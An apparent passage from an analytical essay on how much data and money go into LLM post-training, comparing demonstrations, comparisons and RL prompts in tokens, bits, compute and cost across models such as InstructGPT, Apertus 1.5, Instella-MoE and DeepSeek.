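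The table probably overstates how far the industry as a whole has moved away from human judgements, because open projects with little money have a strong reason to use AI judges. The largest companies may have moved less. Meta's model card for Llama 3 (2024) mentions more than ten million human-annotated examples, without dividing them into demonstrations and comparisons.

The range for RL prompts, 10,000 to 100,000, fits some recent pipelines but is too low for others. Instella-MoE's 29,800 is close to InstructGPT's 31,144, but Apertus 1.5 has more than 11 times as many. Like Rufus-Air, Apertus 1.5 may not have used all its prompts. Its 8-billion-parameter version trained on about a million rollouts, fewer than three per prompt in the pool. If it generated eight rollouts per prompt, it would have covered at most 36% of the pool. Instella-MoE used 64 prompts in each of 1,400 steps, enough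 to go through its whole set three times.

The kind of prompt has changed more than the number of prompts. InstructGPT's prompts were customers' requests, but most recent prompts come with a stored answer or a test. Apertus 1.5's set includes 100,000 mathematics problems, 80,000 prompts that ask for answers satisfying precise rules, and about 37,000 programming problems. The rest include picture puzzles, spreadsheet tasks and 1,600 law exam questions.

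### Recent cases with small datasets

Index SLM used under 100,000 demonstrations, filtered from more than ten million, an apparent exception to the growth in their number. Li and colleagues published their report in July 2026, but Bilibili had released the model in June 2024, and the report's benchmarks compare it only with models from 2024 or earlier. The count is therefore better evidence of how developers worked in 2024 than of a return to small datasets. It also excludes the instruction data in the last 400 billion tokens of the model's pretraining.

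Specialised projects can still need very little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a model that failed every attempt at its task, so training had nothing to reinforce. A few hundred well-formed demonstrations were enough for it to succeed on some attempts. The guide notes that developers often skip comparisons when a program can check the results.

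People still make small datasets when the judgements require expertise. Besides their 2,782 demonstrations, Sencar and colleagues had seven scholars of Islamic thought produce about 5,400 comparisons, mostly by pairing an approved answer with one they had marked as unacceptable. Adding the comparisons to the training made less difference than the demonstrations had. The scholars preferred the model trained with the comparisons in 28% of judgements and the model trained without them in 21%, a gap that could be due to chance.

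### Mid-training

Karpathy's 2023 table listed demonstrations directly after web text. Many pipelines, like Olmo 3's, now have a mid-training stage in between. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as it does with web text, but from a much smaller mixture that includes worked mathematics, code, long chains of reasoning, and questions with answers. Much of this mixture resembles demonstrations in content.

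Liu and colleagues at AMD pretrained Instella-MoE on 7.1 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on about 100 billion tokens of a mixture from Olmo 3. They trained three versions on slightly different mixtures and averaged their parameters. The average score on 12 tests rose from 77.8 to 80.9.

They then trained it on 194 billion tokens that included many long documents, so that it could handle longer inputs. This reduced its score on school maths problems from 77% to 63%. Training on a further 20 billion tokens of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 81.5%, but made the model somewhat worse at handling long inputs. A single pretraining total doesn't show these stages, although the last one changed the maths score by almost 19 points with less than 0.3% of the total tokens.

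Mid-training also affects reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two models over 20 updates, using the same prompts in the same order. Only one of the models had been mid-trained. The mid-trained model's reward was 4% higher, and its answers were 12% shorter. It broke the required format in 0.03% of rollouts, compared with 0.34% for the other model. The experiment was short, so these differences might not last through a full training run.

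The boundary between nanochat's training stages has moved since launch, but much of the data has stayed the same. At launch, the model trained on 568,000 mid-training examples, of which 460,000 were conversations from a public collection called SmolTalk and the rest were multiple-choice questions and school maths problems. It then trained on the 21,400 examples that Karpathy labelled as SFT, some of which came from the same sources.

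The current version of nanochat has no separate mid-training stage, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. *nanochat d24*, a hobbyist's re-run on one graphics card, lists an SFT mixture of all 460,000 SmolTalk conversations, three copies of the multiple-choice questions, four copies of the maths problems, and 280,000 spelling exercises. The total is about 1.07 million examples, which is 50 times the original SFT count but less than twice the original mid-training and SFT counts combined. Some of the apparent growth in demonstrations elsewhere could also be due to how the stages are labelled.

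*Agentic Large Language Models* sets the reverse change as an exercise. Readers move the multiple-choice and maths examples into a separate run, which creates a mid-training stage without changing the training method.

### Repeated rounds and mixed signals

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that companies rarely run the four stages as a single pass, because they keep updating the comparisons, the reward models and the safety rules. Llama 2 already went through five successive versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023.

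In Apertus 1.5, training on comparisons comes after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The 8-billion-parameter version generated 12 answers to each of 242,688 prompts, a judge model scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). The developers had to collect only the prompts beforehand, because the comparisons, like rollouts, were generated during training.

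This version, called online DPO, is hard to place in Karpathy's table, because it uses comparisons in the loss but generates its own answers like reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues tested how well different methods taught the model to follow precise instructions, starting each time from the same SFT model:

| Training after SFT | Score on IFEval, a test of following instructions |
|---|---|
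| None | 80.2 |
| DPO on stored comparisons | 80.0 |
| DPO on the model's own new answers | 86.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, then DPO on new answers | 89.6 |

On this test, whether the answers came from the model in training mattered more than whether the signal was a comparison or an automatic check. The stored comparisons made no difference to the score, though they helped slightly on a test with longer conversations. Training the 70-billion-parameter version on new answers alone led to short, brittle responses, so the developers used 245,898 stored comparisons first.

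Some recent training stages use prompts without comparisons or scores. To teach Apertus 1.5 its charter, a published statement of principles, the developers used 8,354 prompts about safety. The model answered each prompt, and a judge wrote advice on how the answer could follow the charter more closely. The developers then calculated how probable each token of the answer would be with the advice in the model's input, and trained the model to match those probabilities without the advice.

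In its last stage, Instella-MoE also trains on answers it writes itself. An earlier version specialised in following instructions is the teacher for some prompts, and the model from before reinforcement learning is the teacher for the rest. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token of the student's own answers. A four-column table would probably list these prompts under reinforcement learning, though no answer receives a reward.

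### What closed developers and EU rules disclose

Liu and colleagues describe the training data behind recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as opaque. InstructGPT is the last model for which OpenAI published complete post-training counts. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, the company did not say how it had built its datasets, citing competition and safety. The system cards it has published with later models list broad sources: the public internet, partner companies, and material from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI said it trained gpt-oss, whose parameters it released in 2025, on "trillions of tokens" of text.

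Anthropic's system cards list similar sources, including paid contractors, users who allow the use of their data, and text from its own models, but don't give the size of each dataset. In 2022, the company published detailed counts for some of its research, including the comparisons used for HH-RLHF and constitutional AI.

Google lists the kinds of data used for its Gemini models, such as web documents, code, images and human preferences, but not the amounts. It discloses more about Gemma, its family of downloadable models. The largest version of Gemma 3, for example, trained on 14 trillion tokens, but Google did not publish totals for Gemma's demonstrations, comparisons or RL prompts.

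The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. For text, developers need only choose one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The ranges for images, audio and video are similarly broad. The summary covers data from every stage of training, but developers don't have to count demonstrations, comparisons or prompts separately.

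The middle range includes both nanochat's 11 billion tokens and Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion. Post-training data is usually too small a share of the total to move a model into another range, so the size section wouldn't show whether a developer used ten thousand demonstrations or ten million.

The template requires more detail about data sources. Developers must name large public datasets, list the most heavily used web domains, and identify AI models that generated synthetic training data. The first version of Apertus came with documentation in this format, and its developers went beyond the template by releasing the programs that prepared the data.

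## The four datasets measured in text, information, computing and money

Karpathy's table gives the size of each dataset in a different unit: words of web text, written answers, judgements between answers, and requests. These counts don't show whether a million comparisons contain more data than 100,000 demonstrations, since a demonstration may be a single word or a programming session of 10,000 tokens. InstructGPT is the best example for converting all four datasets to common units, because OpenAI published the average lengths of its prompts and demonstrations and the amount of computing used for most of the training.

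### Tokens

According to Ouyang and colleagues, the training prompts average 408 tokens in the demonstrations, 199 in the comparisons and 166 in the prompts for reinforcement learning. With the average answer lengths for labelers' and customers' prompts, 38 and 88 tokens, the demonstrations contain

12,725 × 408 ≈ 5.2 million tokens of prompts

11,295 × 38 + 1,430 × 88 ≈ 555,000 tokens of answers

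The paper gives no average length for the answers that labelers ranked, only a limit of about 1,000 tokens. The table uses an assumed average of 100 tokens, slightly longer than the labelers' own answers to customers. The last column compares each dataset with the 300 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-3.

| Dataset | Items | Tokens in prompts | Tokens in answers | Size relative to pretraining text |
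|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 5.2 million | 0.56 million | 0.002% |
| Comparisons | 33,207 rankings | 6.6 million | 13 to 30 million (assumed) | 0.007% to 0.012% |
| Prompts for RL | 31,144 | 5.2 million | None | 0.002% |

Together the three datasets hold roughly 30 to 50 million tokens, less than one six-thousandth of the pretraining text. Even if every ranked answer had run to the length limit, rather than the length assumed here, the total would be only about a thousandth of the pretraining text.

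The kind of request affects these totals as much as the number of requests. Customers who wanted a summary usually pasted in the text, so summarisation prompts average 424 tokens. Open questions average 89 tokens, and half of them have 18 or fewer. With more summarisation requests and fewer questions, the same number of prompts would contain many more tokens.

Counting examples is even more misleading for recent datasets, which mix very different tasks. In Amazon's *Rufus-Air*, general tool use makes up 39.6% of the demonstrations but only 14.2% of the tokens that count towards the loss. Mathematics and coding with tools together make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of those tokens, because their answers are much longer. The number of examples shows how widely the developers drew on each source, while the number of tokens is closer to how much training each type of task received. The nine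 million examples contain 66.7 million messages, of which the model learns to imitate 23.5 million.

The growth in demonstrations also depends on the unit. Rufus-Air has about 700 times as many demonstrations as InstructGPT, but about 49,000 times as many answer tokens. GPT-3 trained on 540,000 tokens of pretraining text for every token of InstructGPT's demonstrated answers. For Rufus-Air, the ratio is about 850 to one, if its base model trained on the same 23 trillion tokens as the larger model in its family.

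### Bits in a demonstration and a ranking

Tokens are also an imperfect measure, because a model learns little from a token it already predicts with high probability. Bits account for this, since a token with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits. The training loss is the same quantity calculated with a natural logarithm, so dividing it by 0.69 converts it to bits. The sentence "Cheese comes from milk." has an average loss of 2.78, or about 4 bits per token. The demonstration "Brie" plus a stop token carries 9 bits in total.

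Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates the information in each token of pretraining text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. It takes about 11 bits with a model that uses only the frequency of each token, and about 3 with one that also makes good use of the preceding text. Ord considers 3 bits typical of most of pretraining.

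InstructGPT's demonstrated answers average 44 tokens, so at 3 bits per token, the average demonstration carries about 130 bits. Many carry far less. For example, when a labeler marks a tweet as positive or negative, the answer contains at most one bit if the two labels are equally likely, however long the prompt is.

A ranking of K answers can come out in K! different orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so it carries at most

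log₂(K!) bits

Ranking four answers means choosing one of 24 possible orders, which takes 4.6 bits to record. Ranking nine means choosing one of 362,880, which takes 18.5 bits, or about half a bit for each of the 36 pairs. The table converts InstructGPT's datasets to bits and then to bytes. Its last row counts each rollout as either right or wrong.

| Training signal | Number | Bits for each | Total |
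|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 300 billion | About 3 | About 110 gigabytes |
| Demonstrated answers | 12,725 | About 130 | About 210 kilobytes |
| Rankings | 33,207 | At most 4.6 to 18.5 | At most 19 to 77 kilobytes |
| Rollouts with a right-or-wrong reward | 256,000 | At most 1 | At most 32 kilobytes |

Labelers could also rank answers as tied. Allowing for ties raises the limits to 6.2 and 22.8 bits per ranking, and to 26 and 94 kilobytes for the dataset. OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training the reward model, so it's unclear how much of this extra information the model could use.

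The rankings hold less information about what people in general prefer than about what each labeler chose, because labelers often disagree. If each labeler has an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer, a comparison that carries a full bit about the labeler's choice carries only about 0.37 bits about which answer is more popular. The 84% figure is consistent with the agreement rate OpenAI measured.

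InstructGPT's rewards were numerical scores, which could in principle carry more than one bit each. But they came from a reward model trained on the labelers' rankings, so reinforcement learning can't extract more information about the labelers' preferences than the labelers provided, however many rollouts the reward model scores. It does show the language model how the scores apply to its own answers. The prompts contain plenty of text, but the language model doesn't learn to predict them, so they mainly determine what it practises.

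The rankings could fit in a small image file and still have a large effect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' 151-kilobyte program for school maths problems shows that a file this small can greatly change what a pretrained model does, but it doesn't show how many rankings a developer needs.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

A right-or-wrong reward carries one full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate p, the average information is

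−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel combines this with the cost of generating rollouts:

bits per unit of computing = samples per unit of computing × bits per sample

Reinforcement learning on long tasks does poorly on both factors. The model has to write a complete rollout to get one sample, and on a hard task, most samples only confirm that it failed.

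Ord estimates that reasoning models in early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per rollout. Because a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, each rollout provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. A rollout for a long software task might take a million tokens and still end in a single pass or fail. Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, therefore provides tens of thousands to millions of times as much information per token.

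Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests a consequence of this difference. If reinforcement learning provides so few bits, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few parameters. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. It replaces each large table of parameters, W, with

W + γBA

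where γ is a constant and B and A are two narrow tables. Their width, called the rank, determines how many extra parameters there are.

In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, that is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. LoRA with a rank of one, which added about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the entire model. But in supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, low-rank LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded what the added parameters could store.

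Both results match the prediction from the bit count. They are weaker evidence about how much information the model absorbed, because a small change to the model might be enough for these maths problems whatever the training method. The researchers also calculated that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without demonstrations, received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million rollouts. They predicted that LoRA could reproduce its results but didn't run that experiment.

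*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post by bledden, describes a much simpler test with 60 small training runs. The model had to memorise a number between 1 and N. Supervised training reveals the number, while a right-or-wrong reward only rules out one guess at a time. For N = 1,000, the number contains about 10 bits, but a first guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right and yields only about 0.01 bits. Learning by reward therefore takes hundreds of guesses. The runs followed the theory, as one would expect when the model starts with no useful knowledge of the task, whereas an assistant solving a maths problem starts with a great deal.

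### Objections to counting bits

Reinforcement learning works much better in practice than one would expect from the bit counts. Beren (2026) points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining can't do. Training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts provides a signal at every token, yet Beren says it usually works less well than reinforcement learning.

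In Rufus-Air's coding stage, for example, the pass-or-fail results contain at most 29 kilobytes of information if each of the roughly 3,600 problems had 64 rollouts. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still rose from 68.6% to 75.9%.

Beren's explanation is that most of the bits in pretraining are unrelated to the task. To predict a page about programming, a model has to learn the author's choice of words as well as whether the code works. A software test measures only whether the code works. Reinforcement learning therefore gets few bits, but all of them push the model towards success, whereas the useful bits in pretraining are mixed with many irrelevant ones.

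Beren calls this account speculative. It assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, but real rewards also depend on luck and on the format of the answer. So even in training on a single maths prompt, the bits from the reward were only partly about mathematics.

The explanation does fit the limits of reinforcement learning. Beren argues that a strong base model may need only a small, precise change to succeed at a task, and that a few thousand bits can be enough to specify that change. Learning English from right-or-wrong rewards would take far too many bits. This is also a reason to put mid-training before reinforcement learning.

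Ord likewise warns that the counts are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others, since a hasty comment on a discussion board contains many bits that no user will ever need. He suspects that reinforcement learning produces narrower gains because it provides so little information. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that its developers never thought about, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves it on the tasks they chose. If so, a model's test score in a subject targeted by reinforcement learning is now a poorer guide to its abilities elsewhere.

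Bit counts also leave out the work of finding an answer. The solution to a maths problem follows from the problem itself, so in theory a stored answer gives no new information to someone with unlimited time to think. A model has limited time, so feedback on which of its attempts reached the answer saves it a lot of searching. The number of bits in a dataset is a useful check on how much outside information a developer provides, but a poor predictor of how much a model will improve.

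### Computing by stage

Computing is easier to compare, because every stage uses the same kind of arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues report it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations in total.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 98.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.1% |
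| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Karpathy's estimate that pretraining took 99% of the computing is close. The paper gives no computing figure for the reward model, but including it would hardly change the shares. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters and was trained on the rankings once, which would take less than half a petaflop/s-day even if every answer had filled the model's 2,048-token limit.

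The rule that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations gives 3,646 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3, almost exactly the reported figure. For supervised fine-tuning, which made 16 passes through 5.7 million tokens, it gives only 1.1 petaflop/s-days, less than a quarter of the reported 4.9. If the software padded every example to 2,048 tokens, the rule would give 5.1, so much of this stage's computing may have gone to processing padding.

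The 60 petaflop/s-days for reinforcement learning include training on the roughly two million passages of pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in. If each passage filled 2,048 tokens, together they contained 4.2 billion tokens, and training on them took about 51 petaflop/s-days. That would leave only about 9 for writing answers and learning from their scores, or 0.2% of the computing for all training stages.

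Reinforcement learning takes more computing per token than pretraining. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes another 6, so the total is a third higher than the 6 for pretraining. The difference in cost is larger, because a model writes its tokens one after another and, as Beren notes, the chips spend much of their time moving data from memory instead of calculating. Developers may also throw away many of the rollouts, as Amazon did.

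Post-training's share of computing has grown quickly at DeepSeek, according to the company's published figures. Training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took 2.79 million hours on graphics processors, of which about 5,000, or 0.2%, were for post-training. The reasoning model R1, built on V3 and released in January 2025, took another 147,000 hours, about 5% of V3's total, including the work on R1-Zero. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company said that post-training used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as being at the scale of pretraining.

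Not every developer has made this change. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super used 1.2 million rollouts and 25 trillion pretraining tokens. Even if the rollouts averaged 30,000 tokens each, they would total 36 billion tokens, or 0.14% of the pretraining count. Supervised fine-tuning also still takes little computing compared with pretraining. Rufus-Air's nine million demonstrations contain 44.5 billion tokens including the prompts, so three passes through them would take about 0.6% as much computing as pretraining on 23 trillion tokens.

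Karpathy's 99% thus fit InstructGPT well and is still about right for some open models, but it is too high for DeepSeek's recent ones. Reinforcement learning may take well over 10% of the computing for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, given how much effort these companies put into long tasks, but they don't publish the division.

### What the web text would cost

Web text is the cheapest of the four datasets per word, because people wrote it for other reasons and developers usually pay them nothing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training text for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low assumed wages, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

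A rough calculation for GPT-3 gives a similar result. Its pretraining text has about 225 billion words. Writing that much at 1,000 words an hour would take 225 million hours and, at $5 an hour, cost about $1.1 billion. Outside estimates of the cost of training GPT-3 are around $5 million, so the writing would have cost more than 200 times as much.

At the same rate, all of InstructGPT's demonstrated answers would cost only about $2,000. OpenAI must have paid far more, because the labelers also invented tasks, studied instructions and thought about what a good answer would be. A price based on typing speed is far too low for careful writing, so the estimate for web text is conservative in this respect.

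Kandpal and Raffel use their figures to argue that developers should pay the people who produce training data. But the cost of rewriting the web differs from what its authors would charge for permission to use it. Since most pages already exist, many authors might accept much less than the wages for writing them again, though others might refuse at any price. The estimate measures the human labour in the first dataset better than it predicts a market price.

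### Human data compared with computing

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting InstructGPT's data and running all its post-training, including failed experiments, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent training GPT-3.

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the balance has since reversed. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared the total with the cost of computing for the final training runs of six leading models from that year. By this estimate, the data cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing.

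This comparison favours their conclusion because the revenue covers everything these companies sold, including data for other models, evaluation and unsuccessful experiments. The computing covers only the successful final run of each of the six models. Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold in a year, largely because of Mercor, but that can hardly describe the whole market. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites a Forbes figure of about $1.2 billion for Surge AI's 2024 revenue, and Scale AI had about $870 million. At that growth rate, these two companies would have earned only about $24 million between them the year before.

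Zhu and Kang's case studies are more informative about reinforcement learning. For the Chinese model MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning took about 140,000 prompts and $500,000 of computing. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 per prompt, which puts the data at $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the computing. The $100 is a guess, and developers often take such prompts from public collections or generate them with a model. But the data would cost more than the computing at any average price above $3.57 per prompt. SkyRL-SQL, a small project, used 600 examples and $360 of computing to train a model to write database queries. Its break-even price is 60 cents per example, and expert-written prompts easily cost more than that.

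Comparing data spending with everything a company spends on computing gives the opposite result. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* puts spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year across all developers, without explaining the estimate. In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is more than two and a half times what the whole industry would spend on suppliers in half a year at that rate.

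Anthropic's figure includes running its models for customers as well as training them, and the estimate for data leaves out the work that developers do themselves. Human data may well cost more than the computing for a single post-training run, but much less than all the computing a large developer buys. willdepue expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, mainly because public text is running out and developers will have to buy private records or pay experts. That forecast extrapolates from very rapid growth, which cheaper model-written data could slow.

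### Expert labour and practice environments

Mercor recruits specialists to write and judge training data. Its revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document seen by The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be roughly $400 million for those six months.

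PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to do some of this work. At that rate, an attorney who takes 15 minutes to decide which of two draft contracts is better costs $100 and provides at most one bit for a reward model. If the attorney also writes down the reasons or corrects the better draft, the same session could produce a demonstration with hundreds or thousands of bits. Developers who pay for experts therefore have a good reason to collect more than a choice between drafts.

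Prices per item vary even more. In China, suppliers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of how a user behaved in an app, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete record of someone doing a piece of work, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Huxiu also describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Only the first 5% of the items were carefully labelled, and the rest were padding. A developer who counted items, or even money spent, would overestimate how much useful data such an order contains.

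Estimates of China's total spending are hard to reconcile. The same article puts the country's core budget for high-end data at between 1 and 2 billion yuan, at most about $300 million. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies alone. The lower estimate may leave out foreign suppliers, or the two may define high-end data differently.

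Spending on environments for reinforcement learning is even less clear, because suppliers often sell them along with other data. The Forbes estimate includes some environments but has no separate figure for them. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but those discussions are weak evidence of what the company actually spent.

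Investment in the suppliers shows that investors expect demand. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments for training agents (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Bespoke Labs, which also builds them, raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

The price of an environment is a poor guide to the price of a prompt. Once a team has built a simulated shop or music service, it can write many tasks for it, and a model can attempt each task thousands of times. Most of the cost comes before the first rollout, whereas each human comparison costs about the same. An expensive environment can therefore be cheap per rollout, if its tasks stay hard enough for the model to learn from.
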